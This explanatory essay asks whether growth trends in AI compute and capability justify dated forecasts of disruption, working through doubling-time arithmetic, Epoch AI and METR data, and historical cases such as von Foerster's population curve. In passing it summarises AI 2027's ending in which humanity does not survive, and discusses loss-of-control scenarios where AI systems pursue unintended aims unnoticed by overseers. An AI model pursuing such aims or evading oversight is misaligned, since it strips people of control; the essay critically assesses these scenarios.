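# Do exponential trends in AI computing power, funding and deployment support dated predictions of disruption?

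## What the argument from growth trends to dates claims

Many forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform or endanger the world by a stated year rest on growth trends. Year after year, AI companies have multiplied the computing power that goes into their models and the money they spend on it. Forecasters extend these trends to estimate when they will reach a level at which they expect something important to happen. For example, in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the ChatGPT maker OpenAI had dismissed that April, published a 165-page series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Aschenbrenner would consider such a model artificial general intelligence (AGI), a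 term that other writers define differently.

Aschenbrenner had a stake in AGI, as he launched the essays alongside an investment fund for it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Others shared his view. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), described the series as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

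### How Aschenbrenner reached 2027

Aschenbrenner's method is to count orders of magnitude (factors of ten). OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), and GPT-4, released in 2023, took several thousand times as many. Over the longer run, he estimated that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. He estimated that better algorithms add about as much again, because each year developers can reach the same performance with about a third of the computation. Together, these two gains increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year.

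Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and he compared the models' progress to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school pupil. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and therefore another jump of about the same size, from high-school pupil to expert.

The argument combines an extrapolation with an analogy. The straight lines on Aschenbrenner's graph extrapolate effective compute. School ages are not on any measured axis, and he concedes that the comparison with human intelligence is "highly imperfect". The graph also omits what he calls "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, memory and time to reason so that it can use abilities it already has. He expected unhobbling to turn the chatbot into something like a remote employee, but he also called it the hardest of his three ingredients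 to quantify. A good part of the predicted progress towards an automated researcher therefore rests on his judgement about engineering, which may well be sound, rather than on a trend line.

It is not quite clear how strongly he meant the claim. He writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but a few lines later he grants that the error bars are large, that developers could run out of training data, and that unhobbling might stop at "merely expert chatbots".

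### Doubling times and thresholds

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is therefore also constant. Its graph is an ever-steeper curve on an ordinary scale but a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number.

This invented example shows how a forecaster gets a date from a growth trend. AI researchers often measure a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Suppose the best model in January 2026 has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every six months. Suppose also that a forecaster expects companies to hand over whole software projects once the horizon reaches 128 hours, a little over three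 working weeks. Going from one hour to 128 takes seven doublings, or 42 months, so the forecast date is July 2029.

The forecaster assumes that the predicted event will happen when the horizon reaches a threshold of 128 hours. Nothing in the curve singles out that number. The example also shows why people who trust such curves are not much troubled when little seems to be happening. In July 2027, two years before the predicted date, the horizon would be eight hours, a sixteenth of the threshold, and the forecast would be exactly on schedule.

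### The five steps

To get from a growth curve to a dated event, a forecaster needs all of the following:

1. a measured trend, with enough data behind it to give a growth rate;
2. a reason to think the trend will continue until the date in question;
3. a conversion from inputs, such as computing power, to what AI systems can do;
4. a conversion from what the systems can do to effects in the world;
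5. a threshold that fixes the date.

The measured trend is usually the best-supported part of the argument. Developers of the leading models have increased training compute roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the survey's text, and the researchers checked it. The growth rate it reports is somewhat faster than the one Aschenbrenner used.

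Continuation is harder to establish, since no exponential lasts for ever. Growth often follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, but knowing this does not tell us when the levelling will begin. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which forecasters predicted the levelling too early. For example, official forecasters predicted year after year that growth in solar power would level off, but it continued. For a process we don't understand at all, the post recommends a rule of thumb known as Lindy's Law: expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If rapid scaling began in 2019, the median guess in 2026 is seven more years, and the chance that the trend breaks within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

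That rule is meant for total ignorance, but forecasters have some relevant knowledge here. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that a chart of ability against calendar time hides the rapid growth in computing power, staff, data and capital over the same period. If companies stopped enlarging those inputs, progress could slow even though each unit of input contributed as much as before. Forecasters can directly investigate whether companies have the budgets, chips and electricity to keep enlarging them.

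The conversion to ability raises a different difficulty because forecasters measure ability mostly on tidy test problems. The same post supposes that a "messiness tax" reduces models' performance on real work, and that the tax may be a fixed multiplier. If so, it delays the date without changing the slope. In the example above, a model that could handle only an eighth of the task length on real projects would need three more doublings, which would move the forecast from July 2029 to January 2031. A tax that grew with task length would affect the forecast more, because it would flatten the trend line.

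Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasts often conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people build it into widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the comparison may exaggerate the delay, but it shows that a technology can exist long before its effects appear.

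The predicted date can depend more on the choice of threshold than on anything else. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is presumably the time needed to put the machines to work, but the two descriptions are similar enough that a journalist might use them interchangeably.

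### The forecasters

Five organisations supply many of the measurements and forecasts in this debate. Epoch AI collects data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and test scores, and fits trends to them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI models can do and introduced the time horizon, which by its measurements doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy. Metaculus is an online platform that pools many people's predictions. Each question has a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions, which tends to make its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and scenarios.

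The best known of these scenarios is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional company builds coding agents that speed up its own research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on and humanity does not survive.

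### Transformation and catastrophe

*AI 2027* contains two kinds of prediction that need different evidence. Transformative predictions concern changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, such as mass job loss or the automation of research. Catastrophic predictions concern people losing control of AI systems and, at the extreme, human extinction.

Predictions of catastrophe depend less on widespread adoption than predictions of transformation do. Mass job loss requires thousands of firms to reorganise their work, but a dangerous system could do harm from inside the laboratory that built it, so slow adoption is less of a safeguard than it may seem. However, a prediction that humans will lose control also assumes that the systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that the people in charge will fail to notice or fail to stop them. Trends in computing power have no direct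 bearing on these assumptions.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes this point in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. He argues that the story depends on a series of unlikely events, and gives the example of eight independent conditions with a 5% chance each, which together have a chance of about 4 in 100 billion. That figure should not be taken as an estimate, because he picked the 5% for illustration and the conditions are hardly independent. A company that automates part of its research, for instance, becomes more likely to succeed with the rest. The figure also covers only one particular story, and there may be many other routes to the same outcome. But the arithmetic is right, and it applies to milder forecasts too. If each of the five steps above had an independent 80% chance, which is generous for some of them, the whole prediction would have about a one in three chance of coming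 true on time.

Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's five authors, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that detail makes any story less likely to come true. The authors later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published it, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

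### Four positions

Most of the disagreement about dates comes down to four positions.

- The trends hold and are enough. More computing power, with incremental improvements in method, brings AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and large effects follow soon after.
- The trends hold until about 2030 and then slow, because spending, chip design and the recruitment of researchers cannot go on expanding at the present pace.
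- The trends hold but their effects lag by decades, because the slowest parts of production limit what the fast parts can achieve. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth becomes detectable only some time after 2100.
- Research feedback makes growth faster than exponential: AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

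These four positions answer different questions, so one person can hold several of them. Aschenbrenner combines the first two and expects research feedback as well. He thinks the current surge could well produce AGI, but he describes it as a set of one-time gains. He expects that by the end of the decade a single cluster of chips will cost $100 billion or $1 trillion, and that spending can then grow little faster than the economy. If AGI has not arrived within five to ten years, he wrote, "it might be a long way out". The list leaves out researchers such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and holds that language models of the present type cannot reach human-level intelligence, however long the growth trends continue.

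Those who trust the trends often reply that doubters have to explain why growth should stop. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI revenue growth to slow dramatically. That seems fair for revenue, which has a record of growth, but it is less persuasive for predictions that AI's abilities will lead to mass unemployment or catastrophe, because there is no series of past cases to extend.

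A forecaster who relies on research feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, is no longer extending a straight line. *AI 2027* bases its forecast for 2025 and 2026 largely on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and test scores, then raises the trend lines from 2027 to allow for this feedback. It describes the later part of the forecast as much less predictable, and says that progress from a competent AI engineer to a system better than all humans at all tasks could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than described. The forecast allows about a year for that progress, so at the slow end it would take about five years.

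## Turning a growth curve into a date

Once a forecaster has settled on a trend and a threshold, finding the date is arithmetic. Suppose a quantity stands at N₀ on the starting date and doubles every D months. After t months of exponential growth it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D)

Setting N(t) equal to the threshold, solving for t and adding the result to the starting date gives

date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

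The number of doublings between the present level and the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the present level. In the earlier example, going from one hour to 128 hours takes seven doublings.

### From 16 hours to a working month

In March 2026 the best model that METR tested had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A forecaster who thinks software companies will change once AI can do a month's work might set the threshold at 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. That is 10.4 times the present level, or 3.4 doublings. A full working year is 125 times the present level, or 7.0 doublings. Counting from the end of March 2026, the horizon would reach the two thresholds at about these dates:

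| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | March 2030 |

The shortest of these doubling times is METR's estimate for the period since 2024, and the longest is close to METR's average of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

A working year is twelve times as long as a working month, but at the fastest pace the horizon grows from one to the other in less than a year. Doubling the threshold delays the predicted date by only one doubling time, whereas an error in the doubling time adds up over every remaining doubling. Using a doubling time of 207 days instead of 89 delays the date for a working-month horizon by 13 months and the date for a working-year horizon by 27. If the true threshold is ten times higher, the event comes 3.3 doublings later,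 which is ten months at the fastest pace and less than two years at the slowest. People who trust the trends are therefore often unimpressed by arguments about exactly where the threshold lies.

Their reply works only if both thresholds lie on the same measured scale. The AI researchers predicted that the full automation of labour would come 69 years after machines that outperform humans at every task, but they were not comparing two points on one curve.

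The starting level is also uncertain. Sixteen hours was a lower bound at the edge of what METR could measure, because its test set has too few tasks that take a person longer than that. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table becomes one doubling time earlier, and the horizon reaches a working month in October 2026 at the fastest pace and in August 2027 at the slowest.

Planners can use a threshold without committing to a date. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners choose observable triggers, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and revise their long-range assumptions when those triggers occur. But the date and its margin of error still matter to anyone who has to act before a trigger occurs.

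### How far off trend forecasts tend to be

One way to estimate that margin is to check how accurate forecasts would have been in the past if they had extended exponential trends in other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing and beer. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, extended it by up to 20 years and compared the resulting forecasts, 6,391 in all, with the actual costs.

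They treated cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock. Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat each deviation from it as temporary, so that one bad year has no effect on the next. In a random walk the shocks last, so after a year without progress the cost resumes falling from its current level and returns to the old line only if later shocks happen to lower it.

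From this model Farmer and Lafond derived the expected size of the forecast error:

E[(ℰ/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here ℰ is the error in the logarithm of the cost, K̂ is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term τ appears because shocks accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope. A small error in the slope moves the forecast further from the truth every year, but a longer record reduces that error. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K from the same short record.

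With a record of five yearly changes, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 4.5 times a normal yearly shock at five years ahead and 14 times at twenty years ahead. With sixteen yearly changes, it falls to 2.8 times at five years and 7.2 times at twenty. The terms τ and τ²/m are equal when a forecaster looks as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that point, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the slope.

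The forecast errors matched the formula fairly well. They grew at about the predicted rate as forecasts extended further ahead, and they were smaller when forecasts used longer records. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match this larger size by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next, so that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend had implied. The errors include those from several trends that broke abruptly during the period.

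Dividing an error in level by the slope of the trend converts it into an error in date. Solar modules fell in price by about 10% a year from 1980, with typical yearly shocks of 15%, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work with. With these figures, the formula gives a typical error at ten years of a factor of 1.75 in price, or five and a half years of progress at the usual rate. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this to about seven and a half years. So even with three decades of data, someone forecasting when the price will reach a level expected a decade ahead can easily be wrong by more than five years.

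Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more, almost in proportion. If fluctuations were the same size for every technology, a faster trend would give a more precise date, because each year would bring more progress. The larger fluctuations cancel much of that advantage.

These results may not carry straight over to AI, because all the data concern costs, and whether time horizons behave the same way is an open question. The sample also makes extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Still, the rule about the length of the record probably applies to any noisy trend. METR's measurements cover about seven years, so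 uncertainty about the date of a threshold a year or two away comes mostly from ordinary fluctuations in progress. A forecaster who relies only on the faster trend since 2024 has a much shorter record, and in forecasts for 2029 or 2030, uncertainty about the slope would be the larger source of error.

Forecasters sometimes base predictions on a measure of effort instead of time. Wright's law, for instance, relates a product's cost to the total quantity ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on production and found that they usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

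### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Farmer and Lafond's random walk has no upper or lower limit, whereas many real quantities level off. The simplest equation for exponential growth makes the rate of increase proportional to the present level:

dN/dt = rN

The logistic equation adds a ceiling L:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/L)

While N is a small fraction of L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the two equations are nearly identical. The solution of the second is

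N(t) = L ÷ (1 + (L/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

It is hard to tell from early data whether growth has a ceiling. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year, but one keeps growing exponentially, one has a ceiling of 1,000, and one has a ceiling of a million.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
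| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five years and a thirtyfold increase, the exponential and the lower logistic curve differ by 3%. A measurement error of 10%, which would be small for a test of AI ability, is enough to hide that difference. Nor can the first five years of data show whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will produce a value for L, but the value will depend mostly on noise. Yet the exponential is twice as high as the lower logistic curve after ten years and 34 times as high after fifteen.

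The same equations show how much a ceiling matters to a date. If the threshold lies at a fraction f of the ceiling, and the starting level is far below both, the logistic curve reaches the threshold later than the exponential by

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

If the threshold is half the ceiling, the delay is one doubling time. At 90% of the ceiling, it is 3.3 doubling times, and a threshold above the ceiling is never reached. If the threshold is 1% of the ceiling and the quantity doubles every year, the delay is only about five days. That every exponential ends is therefore a weak objection to a date unless someone gives a reason to place the ceiling near or below the threshold.

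### Putting probabilities on the end of a trend

If the data cannot show when a trend will end, a forecaster can still spread the probability over several possible end dates. Epoch AI did this for training compute in 2022. In its data on more than a hundred notable models, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took off around 2010, and about every six months after that. The older rate is close to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Compute can grow much faster than that only if developers keep spending more on each model, and their spending cannot outpace the economy by a wide margin for many years. Epoch therefore assumed that growth would at some point return to roughly the older rate.

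Epoch considered three scenarios for how long the fast trend could last, which differ mainly in how quickly computation gets cheaper. If the cost of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, the trend can continue for about another 8 years, to 2030. If it takes 7 years and specialised chips help somewhat, the trend lasts about 12 years. If it takes 4 years and specialised chips help a great deal, the trend lasts about 18 years. Epoch gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, respectively.

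It then simulated 10,000 possible futures. For each one the program drew an end date from the weighted scenarios, and drew growth rates that reflected the uncertainty in the historical data. Growth does not drop suddenly at the end date in these simulations. It slides from the fast rate to the slow one according to

g* = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w)

where the weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and declines over time. Epoch describes w as falling to one half at the end date. The formula it printed actually gives 0.61, so the simulated slowdown is a little later than described, but this makes no great difference.

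The projected range of training compute widens quickly, from less than a factor of ten for 2025 to more than a factor of 100,000 for 2040. To get a date from these projections, Epoch used the thresholds in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had used comparisons with biological quantities to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI. Her middle estimate was about 10³⁴ FLOP. Epoch's simulations passed it around August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060.

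If training compute kept doubling every six months from Epoch's figure for 2025, it would reach the same threshold around 2039. The possibility that the trend ends adds about seven years to the central date. It also makes the interval lopsided, with 14 years after the central date and 7 before it, because Epoch's scenarios allow the trend to slow down but not to speed up.

Most of this depends on the 75% weight for the shortest scenario, which is a best guess. Epoch published the code so that readers could substitute their own weights, and it called the results projections rather than predictions. The projections leave out better algorithms, which would bring the date forward, and assume that growth at about the pace of Moore's law can continue for decades, which Epoch doubted. I think the method is most useful for helping two people who disagree about the date find out whether they disagree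 about the threshold, the growth rate or the end of the trend.

### A population curve that reached infinity

Extrapolation has failed badly outside AI even with a long record and a close fit. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, which ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They began with the equation for exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, and asked how the growth rate a depends on the size of the population. Among fruit flies in a milk bottle, crowding lowers it, and the result is a logistic curve. Human beings can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers supposed that a larger population would be better at overcoming natural hazards and would therefore grow faster. This led them to

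N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

with k very close to 1. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains until t₀, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date. Their best estimate of t₀ was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was partly a joke, as it was also von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

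The curve missed the historical estimates by only about 7% on average, and the forecast extended a record of nearly two thousand years by just 4%. In an essay for the journal Science that Nautilus describes, the economist Javier Birchenall points out that the curve was initially more accurate than demographers' projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The actual population fell behind the curve from about 1993, according to Newkey-Burden (2026) in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*. The equation gives more than 26 billion people for 2020, but TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026.

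More people and better technology no longer meant faster population growth, because birth rates fell. By 2024 more than half of all countries had fewer births than they needed to keep their populations steady without immigration, according to Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* (2026), and the United Nations expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. More data on the long-run pattern would have given little warning of this change. The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve with figures up to 2023, and in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* he reports a hyperbolic phase that began around 1700 and extrapolates to infinity in 2030.

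Whether this counts as a failed prediction is debatable. The subtitle of the 1960 paper says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two millennia. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date. The 1960 paper also discusses how societies might hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. Its conditional statement was correct, but a reader who ignored the condition and relied on the date would have been badly wrong.

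Some forecasts assume that AI progress speeds up AI research, so that each doubling of a model's ability takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. No real system will become infinitely capable in 40 months, so the feedback must weaken at some point. The forecaster has to judge whether it weakens before or after the model reaches the threshold, because a good fit to past data doesn't settle that.

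### Solar power and the forecasters who expected it to level off

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes long-range energy scenarios, repeatedly underestimated solar growth. Its main scenarios tended to show the world installing new capacity at a roughly constant yearly rate, while actual installations kept rising. If yearly installations double every three years, a forecast that holds them constant will be too low by a factor of about ten after a decade.

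The IEA builds these scenarios on government policies and does not present them as forecasts, but extending the growth curve would have been more accurate.

Falling prices are a large part of the explanation. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Sales rose as modules got cheaper, and larger production runs helped lower prices further. This feedback continued, whereas the feedback behind population growth did not.

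Expert judgement can err in either direction. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Costs there had generally been rising, so extending the recorded trend would probably have improved those forecasts too.

In 1960 a forecaster could not have told the two outcomes apart from how well each curve fitted. Identifying what was driving the growth, and watching whether it still was, would have been more useful. For population that meant birth rates, and for solar power the price of modules.

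### The ceiling-date test

People who doubt a forecast often point to a limit: there is only so much money, electricity or land. Whether the limit matters depends on when the trend would reach it. The formula for dates answers this too, with the limit in place of the threshold:

ceiling date = start + doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present level)

A limit refutes a dated prediction only if the trend would reach the limit before the predicted date. As an invented example, suppose the largest training run draws 100 megawatts of electricity, the figure doubles every year, and no site can supply more than 3,200 megawatts. The trend then reaches the limit after five years. That is compatible with a prediction that an important event will happen in year three, but it refutes a prediction for year eight that requires the largest run's power draw to keep doubling until then.

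Epoch gave 75% of the weight to a scenario in which training compute can keep growing fast until about 2030. That limit is a serious problem for a prediction that needs the fast growth to last until 2039, but it hardly matters for a prediction about 2027.

The test needs care near the limit because growth usually slows before it stops. On a logistic curve, the quantity reaches half the ceiling one doubling time later than the exponential trend predicts, so a prediction dated just before the ceiling is less likely to hold than the simple comparison suggests. Developers may also find a way around a limit. If electricity runs short, they can use more efficient chips or better algorithms, or spread a training run over several sites. The argument from electricity use would then fail, but the predicted event could still happen on time. A prediction that passes the test may still be wrong for other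 reasons.

Von Foerster's curve shows why the choice of limit matters. Lack of space would barely have changed the forecast. With the paper's own figure for the Earth's land area, the curve reaches one person per square metre only about 11 hours before the final date. Births are a much tighter limit. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so even if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population could grow by only about 25% a year. The equation requires a growth rate of roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, which passes 25% about four years before the end. A reader in 1960 could therefore have concluded that the curve had to fail by late 2022, without knowing that birth rates would fall.

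For solar power, the test would have supported extrapolating the trend. A source that supplies 1% of the world's electricity must double six times to supply 64%, which takes 18 years at one doubling every three years. Market saturation was therefore no reason to expect growth to level off within a few years, as it repeatedly did in the IEA's scenarios.

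## Growth in computing power and what limits it

To apply the ceiling-date test to AI, a forecaster needs a growth rate for computing power and an estimate of where its limits lie. Several growth rates are in use, and they are easy to confuse because they describe different quantities. Epoch AI publishes these four:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the leading language models | 5× | 5 months | since 2020 |
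| Computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months | since mid-2024 |

The estimate of fivefold annual growth in training compute has a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of the most notable models of all kinds has grown somewhat more slowly since 2010, by a factor of 4.1 a year. The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

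The figure for chip sales covers every major maker of AI chips. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. This conversion uses peak speeds, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* takes those into account and finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold.

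Epoch AI estimated the growth in the largest data centre's computing power from only ten past record-holders. When it varied their sizes and dates at random within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The record also rises in jumps. Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects no site to exceed it by much until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million each should then bring the record back to the trend. A forecaster who checked progress in mid-2027 might wrongly conclude that growth had stopped.

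Power capacity grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Training compute grows faster than chip sales because developers have been running each training job for longer and on a larger share of the world's chips, though they can't keep increasing that share forever.

### Slower growth since 2024

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice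 as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

Nine months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that total capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch fitted both rates to quarterly sales, so the main difference is that the earlier estimate includes the surge of 2023.

Over four years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies capacity by 119, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 39. The corresponding doubling times are seven and nine months, so a two-month difference in doubling time leads to a threefold difference in capacity. At the slower rate, capacity takes an extra 15 months to reach the level the faster rate reaches in four years.

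### The trend that OpenAI found in 2018

An earlier, faster trend had already slowed. A 2018 OpenAI analysis showed that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown by a factor of 11.5 a year.

A forecaster who applied the ceiling-date test would have had good reason to doubt that growth of 11.5 times a year could last. Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles only about every two years, so developers would have had to multiply their spending on the largest training run by about eight each year. If a run cost $10 million in 2018, its counterpart in 2023 would have cost about $360 billion.

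Growth slowed but remained exponential. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of models ranking among the ten largest at release grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, more slowly than before. It excluded two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because they used unusually large amounts of compute for their time and distorted the trend. The date of the slowdown is uncertain, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019. One possible explanation, in which Epoch is not confident, is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

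OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from then on, it would have doubled ten times by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, reaching 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth of that. At a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, ten doublings take almost five years, so a forecaster who expected an event when compute reached 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have had to move its date from March 2023 to 2025.

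Epoch points out that growth of four- to fivefold a year gives roughly the right training compute for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This is a weak test, because Epoch chose the rate after seeing those models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it gets rates of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. These rates imply between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a range that includes the correct figure but spans almost a factor of ten.

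### How large a training run could be in 2030

If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 will take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether that was technically possible, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow, and for power it considered both a single campus and a network of sites:

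| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts of power. All US data centres together averaged about 20 gigawatts in 2024. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, which brings the total to 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to less precise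 arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's.

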